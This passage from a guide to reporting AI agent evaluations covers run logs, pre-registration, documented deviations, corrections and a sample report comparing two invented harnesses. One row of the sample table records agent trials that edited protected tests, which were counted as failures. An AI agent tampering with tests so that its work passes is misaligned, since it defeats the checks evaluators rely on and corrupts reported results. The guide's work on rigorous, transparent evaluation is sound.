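Runners save some of this information automatically. Inspect writes a log of each evaluation, and Starace used these logs to recover scores, tool calls, tokens and time for every attempt. A script searched the logs for attempts that had ended in a technical error and reran only those, not those that had given wrong answers. The logs were less reliable for cost, because the amount calculated from token counts differed from the amount billed.

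When Inspect or Harbor runs a finished product such as Claude Code, much of the record depends on what that product saves, and Liu and Han found that this may not include the system prompt. The runner's logs also don't include the evaluator's reasons for excluding a trial or publishing one run and not another, so the evaluator has to write those down.

### Pre-registration, deviations and corrections

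Pre-registration means filing a dated plan that states the question, tasks, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting data. Carro and colleagues borrow the idea from medicine and psychology, where it makes it harder to hide unwelcome results or to try many analyses and report only the best. They see a similar risk in AI, writing that developers' own reports on new models give very little information about why they chose particular benchmarks or whether they ran others that they didn't report.

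A plan is rarely followed exactly, and their protocol allows changes as long as the evaluator documents and justifies them. Starace's study is a good example, with a section listing its departures from the plan. Starace turned off reasoning, gave ReAct different tools, and partway through added a rule that dropped the oldest tool results from very long conversations. The rule applied only to reruns of failed attempts, so some model-harness pairings mix attempts made with and without it. Starace had also planned to submit answers to GAIA's hidden test set, which would have provided a check on contamination, but didn't.

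One of the listed changes only renames the planner-actor-rater harness. The plan called it "triframe-style", after METR's Triframe, but the finished design was quite different, and the old name would have encouraged readers to apply the results to METR's harness.

When deviations are listed, readers can see which comparisons to distrust, although listing them doesn't repair the experiment. Without Starace's list, a reader would assume that all three harnesses had the tools in the plan. Evaluators can also abuse registration by running the benchmark privately first, then registering what they saw as a prediction.

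When an error surfaces after publication, a useful correction gives the old and new numbers, explains the cause and lists which conclusions change, as Arjmandi did when double-counted tokens undermined the cost results. An evaluator who has saved the patches and transcripts can correct a faulty grader or cost calculation by redoing only the analysis. A fault in the workspace or the prompt usually means running the agents again.

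### A filled-in report

Liu and Han cite a vendor that advertises a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code with the vendor's own model. To judge a claim like that, a reader needs at least the number of tasks, the uncertainty and the difference between reruns. The report below includes these for an invented comparison of two harnesses, Alder and Birch, with an invented model, Larch 2. Even a short report must keep the items marked "Yes", and the rest can go in a linked file.

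| Item | Entry | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which harness completes more bug repairs with Larch 2? A lead under 3 points is too small to justify switching. | Yes |
| Plan | Filed on 26 October 2026, before the first scored trial. Deviation: two runs per harness instead of three, to save money. | Yes |
| Interests | The evaluator has no ties to the makers of Alder, Birch or Larch. | Yes |
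| Model | larch-2-2026-09-14, from its developer's API; high reasoning effort, default temperature, replies up to 32,000 tokens | Yes |
| Harnesses | Alder 2.4.1 and Birch 0.9.3, automatic updates off | Yes |
| Tasks | All 400 public tasks in RepairSet 1.2 | Yes |
| Prompts | Identical issue text. First requests average 11,240 tokens in Alder and 3,910 in Birch; the release contains every captured request. | |
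| Tools | Alder: shell, file reader, editor, search. Birch: shell only. No subagents. | |
| History | Alder summarizes at 150,000 tokens. Birch stops when the 200,000-token window is full. | |
| Workspace | One image per task, with later commits removed. A file lists all 400 digests (task 1: sha256:4be1…). | |
| Resources | 4 processors and 8 GB of memory guaranteed; kill limit 24 GB | |
| Network | Model's address only; provider's web tools off | Yes |
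| Budgets | 90 minutes and 5 million tokens per trial. Unfinished work goes to the grader. Alder hit a limit in 31 trials, Birch in 12. | Yes |
| Runs | Two per harness, 1,600 planned trials, 2 to 8 November 2026; harnesses alternating, tasks in random order | Yes |
| Exclusions | 19 trials rerun after host or provider faults. Four tasks still lacked a usable result, so both harnesses lose them, leaving 396. If Alder had failed all four and Birch had passed them, Alder would still lead by 3.25 points. | Yes |
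| Violations | Three Alder trials and one Birch trial edited protected tests and count as failures. | Yes |
| Passes | Alder 281 and 287 of 396; Birch 265 and 269 | Yes |
| Paired difference | Alder ahead by 4.3 points (95% interval 1.5 to 7.1, clustered bootstrap over tasks) | Yes |
| Rerun difference | Alder 1.5 points, 38 tasks flipped; Birch 1.0 points, 42 tasks flipped | Yes |
| Cost | Alder $0.62 per trial and $0.86 per solved task; Birch $0.41 and $0.61. The bill for the whole study, including pilots and reruns, was $874. | Yes |
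| Release | Plan, settings, requests, transcripts, patches, grader output, result of every trial, analysis code | Yes (link) |

The short report could open: "Using the model Larch 2, Alder 2.4.1 passed 71.7% of 396 bug-repair tasks and Birch 0.9.3 passed 67.4%, averaged over two runs each. Alder's lead is 4.3 points (95% interval 1.5 to 7.1), while reruns of the same harness differed by at most 1.5 points. Alder cost about 40% more per solved task. Its true lead may be below 3 points, the minimum we had set for switching, and we tested no other model."
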